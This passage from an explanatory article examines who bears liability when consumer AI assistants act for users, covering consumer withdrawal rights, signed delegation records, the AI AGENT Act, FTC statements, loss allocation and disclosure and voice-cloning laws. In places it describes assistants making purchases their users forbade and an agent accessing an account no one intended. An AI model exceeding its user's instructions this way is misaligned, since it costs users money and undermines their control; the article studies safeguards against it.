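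In the EU, Nora may not need to argue about authority, because consumers can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. She could return the shirt and pay at most the return postage. Yeh could not have used this right for his dinner reservation, since it excludes catering and leisure services booked for a specific date.

### When the records fit two stories

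Suppose Nora says her assistant bought a shirt in her name, but her bank believes she bought it herself. The order came from her account with the correct password, and the confirmation sounds like her. These records are consistent with either a forgery by the assistant or a purchase that Nora made and now regrets.

An honest user may therefore be unable to prove that an act was forged, and a dishonest user may be able to blame the assistant for something they did themselves. Nora could tell her assistant to find a shirt but not to buy it, buy the shirt herself in the same browser, and then dispute the charge. The records would look the same as in Luitel's case, where the agent did disobey.

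When the evidence doesn't favour either side, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 disputes over $30 purchases, 800 of them honest and 200 false, and can't tell them apart. Refunding everyone would pay $6,000 to people who are lying, while refunding nobody would leave honest customers $24,000 out of pocket. These numbers would soon change, because easy refunds attract false claims and a bank that never pays has less reason to improve its checks.

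To decide whether an assistant obeyed its user, a court shouldn't rely on a log that the provider could have altered, because the provider may have to pay if the log shows that the assistant disobeyed. Access records are not enough either. Luitel points out that an access token the user approved weeks ago can still allow a purchase today, even if the current instruction forbids one.

Luitel proposes linking the records with a reference number for each task. The provider would turn Nora's request into precise limits, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, and show them to her for approval. It would then sign a record that connects her account, the agent, the task and the limits. The shop would check this record before accepting an order, and each company would store the same reference number in a log that reveals later changes. The number should be short-lived and visible only to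 the companies involved, because companies could otherwise use it to track the user.

This would stop the assistant's purchase at the checkout, as long as Nora approved the limits on a device or screen that the assistant can't operate, as in the safer versions of the Agent Payments Protocol.

Giving the assistant its own credential would also help with false claims. An order placed with that credential would point to the assistant, and one placed with Nora's would point to Nora or a thief. She could no longer buy the shirt herself and plausibly blame the assistant, unless the assistant could also use her credential.

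### The AI AGENT Act and the FTC

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. According to Luitel, the bill defines a "custodial user agent" as one with permission to act for a user in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable manner. Such agents would generally have to keep real-time records of what they do for users. NIST would identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority and for keeping auditable records.

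These records could help Nora show that her assistant exceeded its instructions. However, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking these records to those of the shop and the payment service. NIST's work may not fill this gap soon, since a draft from February 2026 starts with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The bill isn't law, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

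Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), thinks existing law covers a good deal. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, describes a talk on 25 September 2026 in which Ferguson rejected the idea that companies can blame their agents. Ferguson argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need detailed logs of who authorised a task and within what limits.

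Ferguson's view is a statement of enforcement policy and doesn't determine who refunds a shirt. The FTC can act against a company for unfair or deceptive practices, but consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. The comparison with a tool also works less well for a consumer's assistant. A company that deploys an agent chooses and configures it, while Nora's assistant did something she hadn't told it to do. If a tool's user always answers for it, Nora could be liable instead of the provider.

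The same ambiguity affects a California law in force since January 2026. Vogel says it stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it could also prevent Nora from using that defence if a shop sued her. She could still argue that she didn't cause the loss or couldn't have foreseen it.

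Hacking laws are harder to apply, because they often depend on intent. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into an account and nobody meant it to, it may be hard to prove that any person committed the offence.

### Where the loss should fall

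American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* lists who absorbs the loss from an agent's mistake as one of two major open questions for banks. There is a reasonable case for each of the parties:

| Who pays | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| User | Chose the assistant, decides what it can access, and has less reason to make false claims | Can't inspect or repair the model, and may have forbidden the act |
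| Provider | Controls the model and its default permissions, and can spread losses across many users | May face vague instructions and false claims, and a small provider may be unable to pay |
| Bank | Can delay unusual payments and already refunds many thefts | Doesn't see the instruction, and may block all agents to avoid the risk |
| Merchant | Can require proof of authority and take the goods back | May receive an order that looks normal, and may already have shipped the goods |

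The case for making the provider bear the loss seems strongest when an assistant breaks a clear instruction, because only the provider can make the assistant more reliable. If the user gave a vague instruction, or turned off a warning and approved every purchase in advance, it is fairer for the user to bear at least part of the loss. A merchant should pay if it ignored a mandate that forbade the purchase. A user who runs an open-source agent on their own computer may have no provider to claim from.

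The customer could deal with the bank instead of the provider. EU law offers a model in its rules for licensed companies that start payments from customers' bank accounts. If a customer disputes such a payment, the bank refunds it first, then recovers the money from the company if it was responsible. The company must carry insurance or a comparable guarantee. A similar rule for assistants would let Nora get her money back quickly and leave the bank and the provider, which have more evidence and money, to argue about the cause. It would also expose both of them to false claims, so it would work much better if users and assistants had separate credentials.

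Some companies may accept the risk voluntarily to attract customers. American Express is extending its purchase protection to transactions by AI agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. The company also verifies what the user intended, which should make the protection cheaper to offer.

European product liability law will do little for Nora. Under a revised directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, but the law covers injury, property damage and data loss, not purely financial losses such as an unwanted charge. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

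### Whether the assistant has to identify itself

A duty to disclose could prevent some disputes, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an assistant can ask what the user has permitted. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. This seems to cover an assistant built to negotiate with shop staff, but it is less clear whether it covers one that mainly works with its user and occasionally sends an email. If only software sends and reads the shop's messages, there is no person to inform.

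Article 50 also requires those who use AI to create deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The definition includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic, so a clone of the user's own voice can qualify. But the duty falls on "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. Nora could let her assistant phone her mother in her voice without breaching this rule, but she would probably have to disclose the cloned voice if the assistant phoned her clients. For text, the duty applies only to material published to inform the public about matters of public interest, so it doesn't cover a private email in her style.

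American rules are narrower. A California law in force since July 2019 bans using a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. It might apply to an assistant that poses as Nora to sell her bicycle, if she meant to deceive the buyer. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls. That law generally requires prior consent for calls to mobile phones that use an artificial voice. It has no general exception for personal errands, though people who give out their number may have consented to some calls.

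Laws on voice and likeness mainly protect people from others who exploit their identity. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. California has long prohibited the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, voice, signature or likeness. If a provider used Nora's cloned voice in an advertisement without permission, she would have a good claim under either law. But neither law stops her from letting her own assistant use her voice, or requires the assistant to tell the person who answers the phone that an assistant is calling. Neither mentions writing style, so they would probably not stop someone from copying a persona file that reproduces how she writes.
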